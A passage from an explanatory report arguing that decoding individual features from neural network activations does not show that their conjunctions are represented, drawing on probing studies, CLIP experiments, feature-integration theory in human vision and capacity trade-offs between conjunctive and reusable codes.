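# Compositionality and Binding in Neural Representations: Why Decoding Features Does Not Show That Their Conjunctions Are Represented

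## Features, probes and the question of which features go together

An artificial neural network turns a picture or a sentence into long lists of numbers. Researchers can often use these numbers alone to detect individual properties, such as whether a picture contains something red or something square. Binding is the further question of which properties belong to the same thing.

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colors and shapes as a picture of a red circle and a blue square. The pictures differ in which color goes with which shape. Someone who had only a list of the colors and shapes present could not tell which picture it described.

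This report defines a few terms that the literature uses loosely. A feature is a single property that an input may have, such as red or square (some papers say "concept"). A conjunction is a combination of features belonging to one object, such as red-and-square. Binding means representing which features belong to the same object, and a binding error attributes a feature of one object to another. In psychology, *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (Treisman and Schmidt, 1982) defines a dimension as a set of mutually exclusive states, such as the colours, and a feature as one value on it. The two pictures are the smallest case of the problem, because re-pairing features produces a different scene only when at least two objects differ on at least two dimensions.

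### Activations, directions and tokens

A network's activations are the outputs of its units for one input. The activations of a layer with n units form a vector, which is a point in n-dimensional space. Single units often respond to unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for directions in that space that correspond to features.

The idea behind this search is the linear representation hypothesis. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as a weighted sum:

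x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is the activation vector, each vᵢ is a vector of length one that stands for a feature, and aᵢ is the weight of that feature, sometimes simply 1 for present and 0 for absent. To recover a weight, one takes the inner product of x with vᵢ, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results:

⟨x, vᵢ⟩ = aᵢ + (the sum of aⱼ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩ over all other features j)

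The first term is the wanted weight and the rest is interference. If the feature directions are all perpendicular, the interference is zero. But an n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, and a network may represent more than n features, which interpretability researchers call superposition. The directions can then be at best nearly perpendicular, and the readout stays accurate as long as few features are present at once.

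Wattenberg and Viégas see growing evidence for the hypothesis but suspect that it is incomplete. A plain sum suits unordered sets. In their example, adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector describes a scene with both animals but does not specify which one is perched on the other. Similarly, if a network adds up the vectors for red, blue, square and circle, the two pictures get the same x. Such a representation is called a bag of features. The hypothesis does not require this outcome, because one of the vᵢ could stand for "red square". A network could therefore satisfy the hypothesis perfectly whether or not it binds features.

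The choice of vector also matters. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models and many vision models, keeps a separate vector for every token. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, and every layer then revises these vectors, partly through attention, which moves information from one token's vector into another's. A vision transformer divides a picture into a grid of small patches and treats each patch as a token, called a spatial token. Many such models add one extra token that gathers information from all the spatial tokens, and its vector at the last layer serves as a summary of the whole image. People also call this final vector an embedding. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, compares one summary vector for the picture with one for the text.

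With spatial tokens, location can indicate which features go together. If red and square are both encoded in tokens from the left half of the picture, and blue and circle in tokens from the right half, then anyone with the whole grid can work out which colour goes with which shape, even if each token contains only a bag of features. The summary token is a single vector, so any information it preserves about the pairing must be encoded within that vector. Attention makes this difference somewhat less sharp, since the vector for a patch can include features of objects elsewhere in the picture. Anyone who claims that a model binds features, or fails to, therefore needs to specify which of its vectors they mean.

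### Three tools

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations without changing the network. It computes w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant, and returns "red" if the result is positive. The researcher fits w and b to labelled examples, then scores the probe on examples not used in training. The score means little without a baseline. If four pictures in five contain red, a probe that always returns "red" scores 80 per cent. Other useful baselines are the same kind of probe trained on raw pixels, on an untrained network, or on shuffled labels. Accuracy above the baseline shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Wattenberg and Viégas also warn that a probe can easily pick up spurious or redundant correlations.

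A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns, without labels, to reproduce activation vectors after passing them through a wide hidden layer in which only a few units may be active at a time. In a common version, the hidden layer is f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the reconstruction is x̂ = Df + c. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) small. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalises using many units, and λ sets their relative weight. The columns of D form a dictionary of candidate feature directions, which the researcher names by looking at the inputs that activate each one. If activations are sparse sums of random feature vectors, Wattenberg and Viégas expect a capable algorithm of this kind to recover the vᵢ. However, the training objective has no term for pairing, which is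 one reason such autoencoders have trouble with binding.

Activation patching tests what activations cause. An experimenter shows the first picture to a model that answers questions about images, asks what colour the square is, and stores the activations. The experimenter then asks the same question about the second picture, but overwrites the activations at one chosen layer and token with the stored ones. If the answer changes from "blue" to "red", something in the patched activations caused the change. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the same information may reach the output by another route.

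### The binding problem in human vision

Psychologists and neuroscientists debated this problem long before anyone probed a transformer. Treisman (1998), in *Feature binding, attention and object perception*, describes the binding problem as how we "select and integrate the separate features of objects in the correct combinations". Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, explain why brains face it. One neuron might respond to any vertical bar within a wide patch of the visual field, whatever its colour, and another to any dark bar, whatever its orientation. A dark vertical bar activates both, but so does a light vertical bar next to a dark horizontal one, so nobody could tell from the two responses whether the dark bar is the vertical one. The ambiguity disappears when only one object is in view, because both features must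 belong to it. The same is true for artificial networks, so pictures of single objects can't reveal a failure to bind.

*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed that people work out which features go together by attending to one thing at a time. Treisman later set out a version of the theory in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, in which the visual system registers colours, orientations and other features in separate maps, all connected to a master map of locations. Attending to a location retrieves the features there and joins them into one object. When attention is spread over the whole scene, the maps still indicate that some red and a vertical line are present, but not whether they belong to the same object.

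This predicts that people whose attention is overloaded should see the right features in the wrong combinations. Treisman and Schmidt tested this prediction by flashing a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. Hann (1994), in *Perceived Quality and Number of Illusorily Combined Visual Features*, gives the example of T, N and X in pink, green and brown. Observers had to report the digits before the letters and their colours, which was meant to keep them from attending to each letter in turn. They reported some letters in the colours of other letters. By Treisman's account, these illusory conjunctions occurred on about one-third of trials, nearly as often as correct reports.

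Guessing could produce some of these errors. An observer who saw the N but missed its colour might guess and happen to name a neighbour's colour. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes another version of the task that takes this into account. The experimenters named a target in advance, such as a red N, and the observers reported the digits and then answered whether the target had been there.

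| Display | Example for the target "red N" | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target present | red N, green X, blue S | 68% |
| Both target features present, on different letters | green N, red X, blue S | 35% |
| One target feature missing | green N, brown X, blue S | 22% |

The bottom row measures how often people misperceive a feature or guess. In the middle row, they can also combine the N with the red of another item, and false alarms rise by 13 percentage points. Some observers may still never have seen a red N. They may have noticed some red and an N, and answered "yes". Prinzmetal considers this kind of feature counting as a rival explanation for a similar result of his own, and argues against it partly because his observers spontaneously mentioned seeing shapes that were not in the display. Whether observers counted features matters a good deal for claims about what people consciously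 see, but less for claims about binding, since an observer who tallies features without their pairing has also failed to bind them.

The evidence for the role of attention is weaker. Treisman and Schmidt found that the effect disappeared when they dropped the digit task, but Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions: Does inattention really matter?*, note that this also changed the exposure time, the uncertainty about location and the delay before the report. The size of the effect is also not a fixed property of human vision. According to *Demystifying visual awareness*, the experimenters varied the display time to set the difficulty, and one would expect people to make these errors when the task is neither too easy nor hopeless. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, failed to get illusory conjunctions in several early attempts, even under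 the conditions the theory was supposed to require. They attribute most published cases to crowding, the interference between items that lie close together in the visual field, but this does not explain some cases with widely spaced items. In one of their experiments, the effect shrank but did not disappear when observers reported the letter before the digits, so memory lapses during the digit report cannot be the whole explanation.

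So the theory may need revision, but the errors themselves look real. Reynolds and Desimone cite a patient, R.M., who had lost tissue on both sides of the brain, including in the parietal lobes, which researchers link to the control of attention. When shown two coloured letters, he often swapped their colours, even after looking for up to ten seconds.

Recent brain scans provide a closer parallel to the problem with probes. In an abstract for the 2026 Vision Sciences Society symposium *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu report that they could decode both colour and form in all but one region of the human ventral pathway, the stretch of visual cortex that supports object recognition. The regions generally did not carry information about particular conjunctions of the two. Functional MRI pools the activity of many neurons, so the missing conjunctions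 may exist at a finer scale. In convolutional networks, an older family of image-recognition models, Taylor and Xu found that the coding of colour and form became more conjunctive from layer to layer. Results about brains therefore do not necessarily carry over to networks, and each network needs to be measured separately.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the artificial version of the problem back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. They illustrate it with a code that has separate parts for colour and shape. This code is in the same state for a red apple and a green pear as for a green apple and a red pear. The older name for this is the "superposition catastrophe", where superposition means laying the codes of several objects on top of one another, not packing many features into few dimensions. Greff and colleagues also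 make the bolder claim that the inability to bind is why neural networks, as of 2020, failed to generalise as people do.

### Compositionality in the narrow sense

The other relevant property is compositionality, a term that often causes confusion. In the narrow sense, a representation is compositional if its features can be decoded separately and reused across combinations. One can test this directly by training a probe to tell red from blue using only squares, then trying it on circles. If the probe still works, the network has one direction for red that serves both shapes. If it fails, the network may encode red differently for each shape.

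Linguists and philosophers use "compositional" in a richer sense, in which the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the parts fit together. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same words but different meanings, and an account of meaning has to distinguish them. This sense of compositionality therefore includes something like binding. A vector can be compositional in the narrow sense without it, because "dog", "cat" and "chased" may be decodable from the vector, in this sentence and in any other, even if it doesn't encode who did the chasing. Greff and colleagues lean towards the richer sense when they treat binding as a precondition for a compositional understanding of the world.

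On the narrow definition, compositionality and binding can each occur without the other. A plain sum of feature vectors is compositional but does not bind the features. A network that gave red squares their own direction, unrelated to the one for red circles, would bind color and shape without being compositional.

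## Why decoding every feature leaves the conjunctions open

Suppose linear probes can decode every colour and every shape from a network's activations without error. Even though each object in these scenes is just a colour and a shape, this would not show that the network represents the objects, and better probes would not help.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, describe a scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code, F, has one entry per feature, with a 1 if that feature occurs anywhere in the scene. The object code, O, has one entry per conjunction of features, with a 1 if an object in the scene has that conjunction.

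| Scene | F (red, blue, square, circle) | O (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Red circle and blue square | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

With these two codes, the argument takes four steps:

1. O determines F. Anyone who knows which objects are in a scene can list their features.
2. F does not determine O. The two scenes in the table have the same F and different O.
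3. If feature probes never make an error, the activations determine F, because the probes compute F from them. The probes' success guarantees nothing else about the activations.
4. Error-free feature probes are therefore compatible with activations that are identical for two scenes containing different objects.

A network whose activations are just F would be an example of step 4. A probe for red would need only one unit and would always be right, yet the two scenes would produce the same activations. The argument doesn't imply that any actual network is like this. A network may well encode the conjunctions too, but the success of the feature probes is no evidence that it does.

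### How much the features leave open

The amount of missing information grows quickly with the number of objects. If n objects all differ in colour and in shape, the first colour can go with any of the n shapes, the second with any of the remaining n − 1, and so on, so a single feature code fits n × (n − 1) × … × 1 = n! pairings. That is 2 pairings for two objects and 720 for six. If all pairings are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ n! bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Going from two objects to six therefore raises the missing information from 1 bit to about 9.5 bits, while the number of features to detect rises only from 4 to 12.

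The gap is wider if objects can share features. When two colours and two shapes are all present, they fit seven object codes: the two in the table, four with three objects each, and one with all four objects. With six colours and six shapes, the count exceeds 57 billion, or nearly 36 bits. Huang and colleagues calculated 47.73 bits for scenes with all 7 colours and all 7 shapes in one of their datasets. Pairing the same features one-to-one would leave 12.3 bits.

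These numbers depend on the assumption that any colour can go with any shape. In a photograph that contains something yellow, something red, a banana and a strawberry, the banana is almost certainly yellow and the strawberry red. A system could work this out from the four features and general knowledge of fruit, without having encoded the pairing in that photograph. To avoid this problem, researchers need scenes in which every combination can occur. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, used synthetic scenes because they knew of no real-world dataset with such complete coverage.

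### Why a sum of feature vectors loses the pairing

The feature code is an artificial example of a representation, but the same thing happens with the vectors of real numbers that networks use. Suppose a network represents a scene by adding up one vector u for each object. The vectors for the two scenes are

x₁ = u(red square) + u(blue circle)

x₂ = u(red circle) + u(blue square)

and the difference between them is

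x₁ − x₂ = u(red square) + u(blue circle) − u(red circle) − u(blue square).

Suppose each object's vector is a sum of feature vectors, so that u(red square) = v(red) + v(square), and likewise for the others. Each of v(red), v(blue), v(square) and v(circle) then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the difference is zero.

A decoder is a function of x, so it can't systematically give different answers for two scenes that produce the same x. This is true of both linear decoders and deep networks, however much data they have seen and however many dimensions x has. In a test with equal numbers of the two scenes, any decoder will be right half the time on average. Averaging the object vectors instead of adding them, rescaling x to length one, or passing it through more layers doesn't help. This explains the ambiguity that Greff and colleagues illustrate with apples and pears.

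For the scenes to differ, the object vectors need an interaction term, which is the part of an object's vector that is not a sum of its feature vectors. If u(red square) = v(red) + v(square) + e(red square), and so on, the feature vectors still cancel and leave

x₁ − x₂ = e(red square) + e(blue circle) − e(red circle) − e(blue square).

One extra unit is enough for a linear probe to tell the two scenes apart. Let red be +1 and blue −1, let square be +1 and circle −1, and let the unit hold the product of each object's two numbers, summed over the objects in the scene. In the first scene, the red square and the blue circle each contribute +1, so the unit's value is +2. In the second, the red circle and the blue square each contribute −1, so its value is −2.

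Products are only one kind of interaction, but Uselis and colleagues found them useful for describing trained networks. They trained models on synthetic scenes, then fitted formulas to predict a model's vector for each scene from the list of objects in it. Vectors predicted by purely additive formulas were enough to decode the features but not the objects. Adding products to the formulas made the objects decodable too, even for combinations not used in the fitting.

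The interaction term can matter even if it is small compared with the rest of the vector, because a probe can use a small signal as long as it is larger than the noise. In CLIP, Uselis and colleagues found that sums of feature vectors explain up to 84 per cent of the variance of the text embeddings for two-object scenes and 71 per cent for the image embeddings. Sums of object vectors explain roughly ten percentage points more. The first two figures do not show that CLIP's embeddings are close to bags of features, because any information about the pairing would be in the variance that the feature vectors leave unexplained.

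Taylor and Xu (2022), in *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction across the human ventral visual pathway*, applied the same logic to brains, using a design adapted from an earlier study. Volunteers in a scanner watched spirals that were red or green and wound clockwise or counterclockwise. In some blocks, a red clockwise spiral alternated every second with a green counterclockwise one. In others, a red counterclockwise spiral alternated with a green clockwise one. Functional MRI is too slow to separate the two spirals, so the measured pattern is roughly the sum of the responses to both, like x₁ and x₂. In both kinds of block, each pixel was red for a quarter of the time, green for a quarter and black for half. If a brain region merely added up colour and orientation, its response would be the same in both kinds of block.

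Taylor and Xu found evidence of interactions between colour and orientation in several early visual areas. In a second experiment, they replaced the spirals with curvy and spiky patterns. They could decode both colour and curvature from most of the regions but found no evidence of an interaction between the two. The scans may have been too coarse to detect one.

### Why single objects cannot test binding

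Many datasets show one object at a time, and a probe for "red square" trained on such data can look convincing. Let r be a reading that is 1 if the scene contains red and 0 otherwise, and let s be the same for square. The probe can just add the two readings and answer "yes" if r + s > 1.5.

| Scene | r | s | r + s − 1.5 | Probe | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
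| Red circle | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | no | no |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | no | no |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | no | no |
| Red square and blue circle | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Red circle and blue square | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | no |

The probe makes no errors on single objects, even though the two readings carry no information about how features are paired. On the last scene, it reports a red square that isn't there. Testing it on more pictures of single objects would not reveal this error, because F determines O when there is only one object.

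Even tests with two objects can be too easy. Suppose there are eight colours and eight shapes, and each scene contains two objects that differ in both. Half of the test scenes contain a red square, and the other half are drawn at random from the scenes that don't. Only one in 31 scenes without a red square contains both a red object and a square, so a probe that detects only whether red and square are both present would score above 98 per cent. Its score falls to 50 per cent if every test scene without a red square contains a red object and a separate square.

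Uselis and colleagues build this harder comparison into their controlled experiments. They count a model as recognising concepts if it scores every feature in the scene above any absent feature of the same kind, and as recognising objects if it scores every object in the scene above any absent object. To test object recognition, they compare the true objects with wrong ones made by swapping features between them. For a red square and a blue circle, the wrong candidates are a red circle and a blue square. A green triangle would be a poor choice, since a model could reject it just by detecting that nothing in the scene is green.

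Probe accuracy also depends on the number of objects. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), linear probes for the attributes of particular objects reached an accuracy of about 0.9 on CLIP's embeddings of images with two objects, but only about 0.6 on images with many. The lower accuracy is still well above chance, but the two-object result would have been a poor guide to crowded scenes.

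In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue that a test should be solvable only with the ability it is supposed to measure. They give an example from animal psychology in which an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Researchers used to count success as evidence that the animal could reason about sameness, but later experiments showed that some animals solved the task by responding to how varied the items were. Similarly, applying a threshold to two feature readings can be mistaken for detecting a conjunction.

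### When the probe finds a feature that the code does not use

Successful feature probes also don't show that a network reuses its features. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, makes this point with an example code borrowed from Thorpe. The code has a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape, such as one for red squares and another for red circles. A linear probe for red can give a weight of 1 to each neuron that stands for a red shape and 0 to all others, and answer "yes" if the total is above one half. This probe is always right, but Olah thinks we shouldn't describe the code as having a "red" feature.

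This code binds features together, so it can represent any set of objects, including a red circle together with a blue square. A neuron in the next layer could use only a weighted sum to respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. But the code's representations of red squares and red circles have nothing in common.

The probe's own weights define a direction for red, and later layers could use this direction as easily as the probe does. Olah's remark is therefore partly a judgment about what should count as having a feature. But a code with a neuron for each conjunction still differs in practice from a bag of features. If the experimenter trains the probe only on squares, starting from weights of zero, the neurons for red circles and blue circles stay silent and their weights stay at zero. The probe will then be perfect on squares and no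 better than chance on circles. With a bag of features, the same training would produce a probe that works for both shapes.

A probe for red can be perfectly accurate both on a code that reuses features without binding them and on a code that binds features without reusing them, so we can't tell from its accuracy which kind of code the probe was applied to.

Neuroscientists have run into a similar problem. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue against a common assumption that they call the Decoder's Dictum, which holds that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They say this is false. Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018), in *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*, criticise a closely related inference. Some researchers conclude that the brain uses a set of stimulus features because those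 features successfully predict brain activity. In Popov and colleagues' simulations, predictions succeeded even though the code used to make them was systematically different from the code being predicted.

In one such simulation, the stimuli were the numbers from 0 to 99,999. The simulated brain activity for each number was its binary form, a string of 17 ones and zeros, and the features were its five decimal digits. A linear regression, fitted on 90 per cent of the numbers, predicted the binary digits from the decimal ones. The simulation then ranked all the binary patterns in the remaining 10 per cent by how close they were to each prediction. On average, the correct pattern was closer than about 70 per cent of the others, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

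A binary number contains no decimal digits, but the prediction works because both notations describe the same quantities. The highest of the 17 binary places stands for 65,536, so it always holds a 1 for numbers from 70,000 upwards and a 0 for numbers below 60,000. The first decimal digit therefore predicts it most of the time. An accuracy of 70 per cent is modest, but brain studies often draw conclusions from predictions that are merely better than chance. By that standard, the simulated brain would appear to represent numbers in decimal. Olah's example is a stronger case because its probe makes no errors.

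### Does location settle the pairing?

Location might seem to solve the problem, since a network's spatial tokens can indicate that the red and the square are in the same place. Huang and colleagues note that, in practice, location often distinguishes objects that are otherwise alike.

However, adding "left" and "right" to the list of features doesn't help. The feature code would then record red, blue, square, circle, left and right, and would fit four scenes instead of two. To pair red with the square, one needs to know that red is on the left and that the square is too, and each of these facts is a conjunction of a feature and a place. Spatial tokens encode such conjunctions, so a network that keeps them has a binding code that links colour and shape through location. The objection is right that such a code can settle the pairing, but feature probes that only test whether red occurs somewhere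 would not reveal the pairing.

This kind of binding is also easy to lose. Many networks pool their spatial tokens by averaging them into one vector. If each token is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, the average is a bag of features that doesn't preserve which colour went with which shape. Adding a position vector to each token doesn't help, because the average contains the same position vectors whichever object was on the left. The pairing can survive pooling if the tokens already contain an interaction between colour and shape, or if position interacts with both. How much survives in a given network therefore has to be measured. Huang and colleagues recovered far more of the pairing from a vision transformer's spatial tokens than from its summary token.

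Objects are also usually larger than one patch. The middle of a large square may show its colour but none of its corners, and a corner may be closer to a neighbouring object than to the middle of its own. To use location, a network must therefore also work out which patches belong together. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) treats this as separate information, and models each token's vector as the sum of a feature part and a binding part. The experimenters train a probe to decide whether two tokens come from the same object. The probe projects both vectors into a smaller space and takes their inner product. If two patches look identical but belong to different objects, their feature parts should be almost the same, so most of the difference between their tokens is assigned to the binding parts. Under this model, any difference in position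 counts as part of the binding information.

Properties other than location can also link features. Suppose a network gives the features of larger objects larger weights. A large red square and a small blue circle would then produce strong readings for red and square and weak ones for blue and circle, so the features could be paired by strength. The additive proof doesn't cover this case, because the network multiplies each object's features by the object's size, and multiplication is an interaction. But the link disappears when the two objects are equally large. Experimenters testing whether a network binds colour to shape in general have to rule out such cues. Taylor and Xu's spirals, for instance, appeared one after the other in the same place and at the same size.

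### Do probes that transfer show more?

The transfer test for compositionality checks whether a probe trained on squares also works on circles. Success is better evidence than ordinary accuracy, and it would rule out the code with one neuron for each pair.

But this is evidence of reuse. A bag of features passes the test perfectly, because v(red) is the same vector for every shape. It would still pass if the test held out more combinations or included more features.

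Successful transfer also does not show that a code has no interactions. Taylor and Xu point out that transfer can succeed even if most units respond to particular combinations, as long as a small subset respond to colour regardless of form. They therefore also tested for interactions directly, by subtracting the response to red counterclockwise spirals from the response to red clockwise ones, doing the same for green, and training a classifier to tell the two differences apart. If a region only adds its responses to colour and orientation, colour cancels out of both differences and the classifier should perform at chance. Above-chance performance means that the effect of orientation depends on colour.

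Transfer of the ability to recognise objects would be evidence of binding. Uselis and colleagues test for this in the models they train from scratch. They leave some combinations of features out of training, build the test scenes only from those combinations, and check whether the model can tell the true objects from ones with swapped features. For example, a model trained on red circles and blue squares, but never on red squares or blue circles, might have to recognise a red square next to a blue circle. A bag of features can't do this, because it gives the same score to the true and the swapped objects. Nor can a code with a separate unit for each familiar combination, because it has no unit for a new one.

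## Separate codes for each combination versus reusable feature codes

The size of the trade-off between preserving which features belong together and covering new combinations depends partly on how many units a network has and how many objects it must represent at once.

### Thorpe's four codes

In 1989, Simon Thorpe drew up four codes for coloured shapes, ranging from "local" to highly distributed. Olah thinks this single scale conflates composition with superposition. Composition means representing an object by combining representations of its features, while superposition means representing more items than there are units.

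Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which makes 16 kinds of object, and every unit is either on or off.

| Code | Composition | Superposition | Units | What it can reliably hold at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | no | no | 16 | any set of kinds |
| Semi-local | yes | no | 8 | any set of features, but the pairing only if all objects share a colour or all share a shape |
| Semi-distributed | yes | yes | 6 | one object |
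| Dense | no | yes | 4 | one object |

Olah used the local code, which has one unit for each kind, in his argument about probes. It can hold any of the 65,536 possible sets of kinds, although it represents two red squares the same way as one. A linear readout (a weighted sum with a threshold) can select any set of kinds by giving a weight of 1 to the units in the set.

The semi-local code has four units for colours and four for shapes. A linear readout can select red objects or squares, and it can select red squares if only one object is present. But it can't select both red squares and blue circles while rejecting red circles and blue squares. To do so, the weights for red and square would have to add up to more than the threshold, as would those for blue and circle. The weights for red and circle would have to add up to less, as would those for blue and square. Both pairs of sums use the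 same four weights, so the total of those weights would have to be both more and less than twice the threshold, which is impossible.

The dense code gives each of the 16 kinds its own on-off pattern across four units. If we number the kinds from 0 to 15 and write the numbers in binary, the patterns for kinds 3 and 5 are 0011 and 0101, which add up to 0112. The patterns for kinds 1 and 7, 0001 and 0111, have the same sum, so the code fails with two objects because different pairs can be indistinguishable. Even with one object, a linear readout can select only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible sets of kinds. Olah notes that the sets for most colours and shapes are not among them.

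In the semi-distributed code, units A and B together stand for green, and D and E together for square. For the other colours, A alone could stand for red, B and C together for blue, and C alone for yellow. With three similar units for shape, the code needs six units, and a linear readout can identify the colour and shape of a single object. But red and blue together activate A, B and C once each, and so do green and yellow. When there are two objects, the activity may therefore not determine which features are present, let alone how they are paired.

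### Why the two strategies compete

Olah argues that composition and superposition draw on the same limited supply of patterns. A group of m on-off units has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, each of the 2ⁿ combinations needs its own pattern, so n can't be larger than m. If exactly one feature occurs at a time, n can be as large as 2ᵐ, but retrieving the features then requires a non-linear readout.

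With 20 units, a network can represent 20 features that combine freely, or 1,048,576 features that never occur together. If exactly two features occur at a time, 20 units have enough patterns for 1,448 features. A network can therefore use both strategies if its features are sparse, meaning only a few are present at once. Olah describes this as storing extra features in the "holes" left by combinations that rarely or never occur.

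The local code has the minimum number of on-off units needed to represent every set that can be drawn from 16 kinds. There are 65,536 such sets, and each needs its own pattern, which requires at least 16 units. The semi-local code has eight units and so at most 256 patterns, which means that most sets must share a pattern with another set, whatever the units stand for.

### What each code costs

The difference in size grows rapidly as objects have more properties. Four properties with ten values each need 4 × 10 = 40 feature units, or 10⁴ = 10,000 conjunction units. A fifth property with ten values would add 10 feature units or 90,000 conjunction units. Adding an eleventh colour to the original four properties would take one more feature unit or 1,000 more conjunction units. Superposition can shrink the feature code further. Five units form ten different pairs, so if each of a property's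 ten values activates its own pair, five units are enough for that property and 20 are enough for all four.

Separate codes also take more examples to learn. Frankland, Webb and colleagues, in *No Coincidence, George*, compare learning a separate code for every state to collecting a full set of coupons at random. If all 10,000 combinations are equally likely, a learner needs nearly 98,000 examples on average to see each one. It would see all 40 feature values within a few dozen examples.

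With the feature code, what a readout learns about one object also transfers to others, because objects share features. With conjunction units, as with the probe trained only on squares, a readout learns nothing about objects outside its training. With feature units, one training step on an object, starting from zero weights, raises the weights of its four features equally, so an object that shares three of them gets three quarters of the trained response. This is useful if similar objects call for similar responses, but otherwise it causes interference that further training has to undo.

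Interference also arises when several objects are present. If a scene contains a red square and a red circle, the cue "red" doesn't single out either one. If two objects differ in all four properties, each of the other three properties can be matched with the first in two ways, so eight different pairs of objects produce the same state in the 40 feature units, while each pair produces a different state in the conjunction units.

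Forty units have enough patterns to avoid this confusion. In principle, they could distinguish every set of three objects drawn from the 10,000, but not every set of four. The feature code loses track of which features belong to which of two objects because of how it assigns patterns, not because it has too few. Other codes, such as tensor products, can keep features reusable and still record their pairing. However, with a fixed number of units, no code can do this for an unlimited number of objects.

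### Capacity limits as a cost of reuse

People also have trouble handling many things at once. In a 1956 article, the psychologist George Miller noted that people can hold about seven random digits in mind, and that a similar limit appears when they match a tone to one of several reference tones. He thought the similarity was probably a coincidence. In the first version of the paper, Frankland, Webb and Cohen propose a common cause, which they call the "curse of compositionality".

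In this account, the brain slowly learns codes for colours, shapes and places and reuses them across scenes. To represent a new scene, it quickly adds temporary links that record which features go together. Frankland and colleagues use a Hopfield network as their model, in which units that are active together become more strongly connected, so that part of a pattern can later retrieve the rest. Such networks fail abruptly once the number of stored patterns exceeds a critical fraction of the number of units.

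The revised version uses the term "curse of generalization" instead, and attributes the problem partly to similarity. If red and orange have similar codes, what is learned about red carries over to orange, but noise is more likely to turn one code into the other. Composition also makes codes more similar. Suppose every object has a 1,000-bit code that gives 250 bits to each of four properties. The codes for two objects that differ only in colour can then differ in at most 250 bits.

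Frankland and colleagues compare such codes with the Singleton bound, an upper limit on the minimum distance between codes. For 10,000 objects, the bound is about 990 bits. Binary codes can't get near it at these sizes, so the comparison exaggerates how much distance is lost through composition. Among any three binary strings, at most two of the three pairs can differ at a given position, so some pair must agree on at least a third of its bits. With thousands of strings, the best possible minimum distance is about 500 bits. But the same reasoning limits ten colour codes of 250 bits to a minimum distance of 138, so composition still reduces the distance to between a quarter and a third of what separate codes could achieve.

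To measure the effect on performance, Frankland and colleagues simulated a world with two properties, each with 256 values arranged in a circle. In a similarity test, the model had to pick which of two items was closer to a probe on one property. In an identification test, it received one feature of an item from a set and had to report the item's other feature. The model did best on the similarity test when similarity extended over an intermediate range of neighbouring values. Widening that range always made identification worse, especially in larger sets. At settings that favour generalization, Frankland and colleagues report a capacity of around 2.5 bits, which they equate with roughly seven items, although 2.5 bits is strictly a choice among five or six.

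Each simulated item was a concatenation of its two features, so the correct pairing was built into the model. Its limit therefore came from confusing similar values, not from pairing features incorrectly. This supports the broader claim that reusing feature codes makes items harder to distinguish, but it doesn't show that a compositional code must fail to bind features.

Frankland and colleagues describe two ways around the limit. One is to process items one at a time, which is how they interpret the role of attention in Treisman's theory, but this takes time. The other is to learn dedicated conjunctive codes for frequent combinations, much as people can remember a string of digits as a single date, but learning new codes takes practice.

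### A formula for generalization and identification

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, turn the conflict into a formula. In their setting, a model sees n stimuli and then a probe. It picks each stimulus with a probability proportional to its similarity to the probe. Two quantities summarise how well it does:

- Generalization, p_S, is the probability that the model picks the stimulus closest to a randomly drawn probe.
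- Identification, p_I, is the probability that it picks the right stimulus when the probe is identical to one of them.

In the simplest version, similarity is 1 if two items lie within a distance ε of each other and 0 otherwise. Nurisso and colleagues call ε the resolution, and a larger ε means that items farther apart count as similar. Let b be the probability that a randomly drawn stimulus lies within ε of the probe.

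With two stimuli, the formulas take only a few lines to derive. In the identification test, the matching stimulus is always in range. The other one is also in range with probability b, and the model then has to guess, so it makes an error with probability b/2:

p_I = 1 − b/2

In the generalization test, exactly one stimulus is in range with probability 2b(1 − b). That stimulus must be the closer one, so the model is right. In all other cases it guesses, which gives

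p_S = ½ + b(1 − b)

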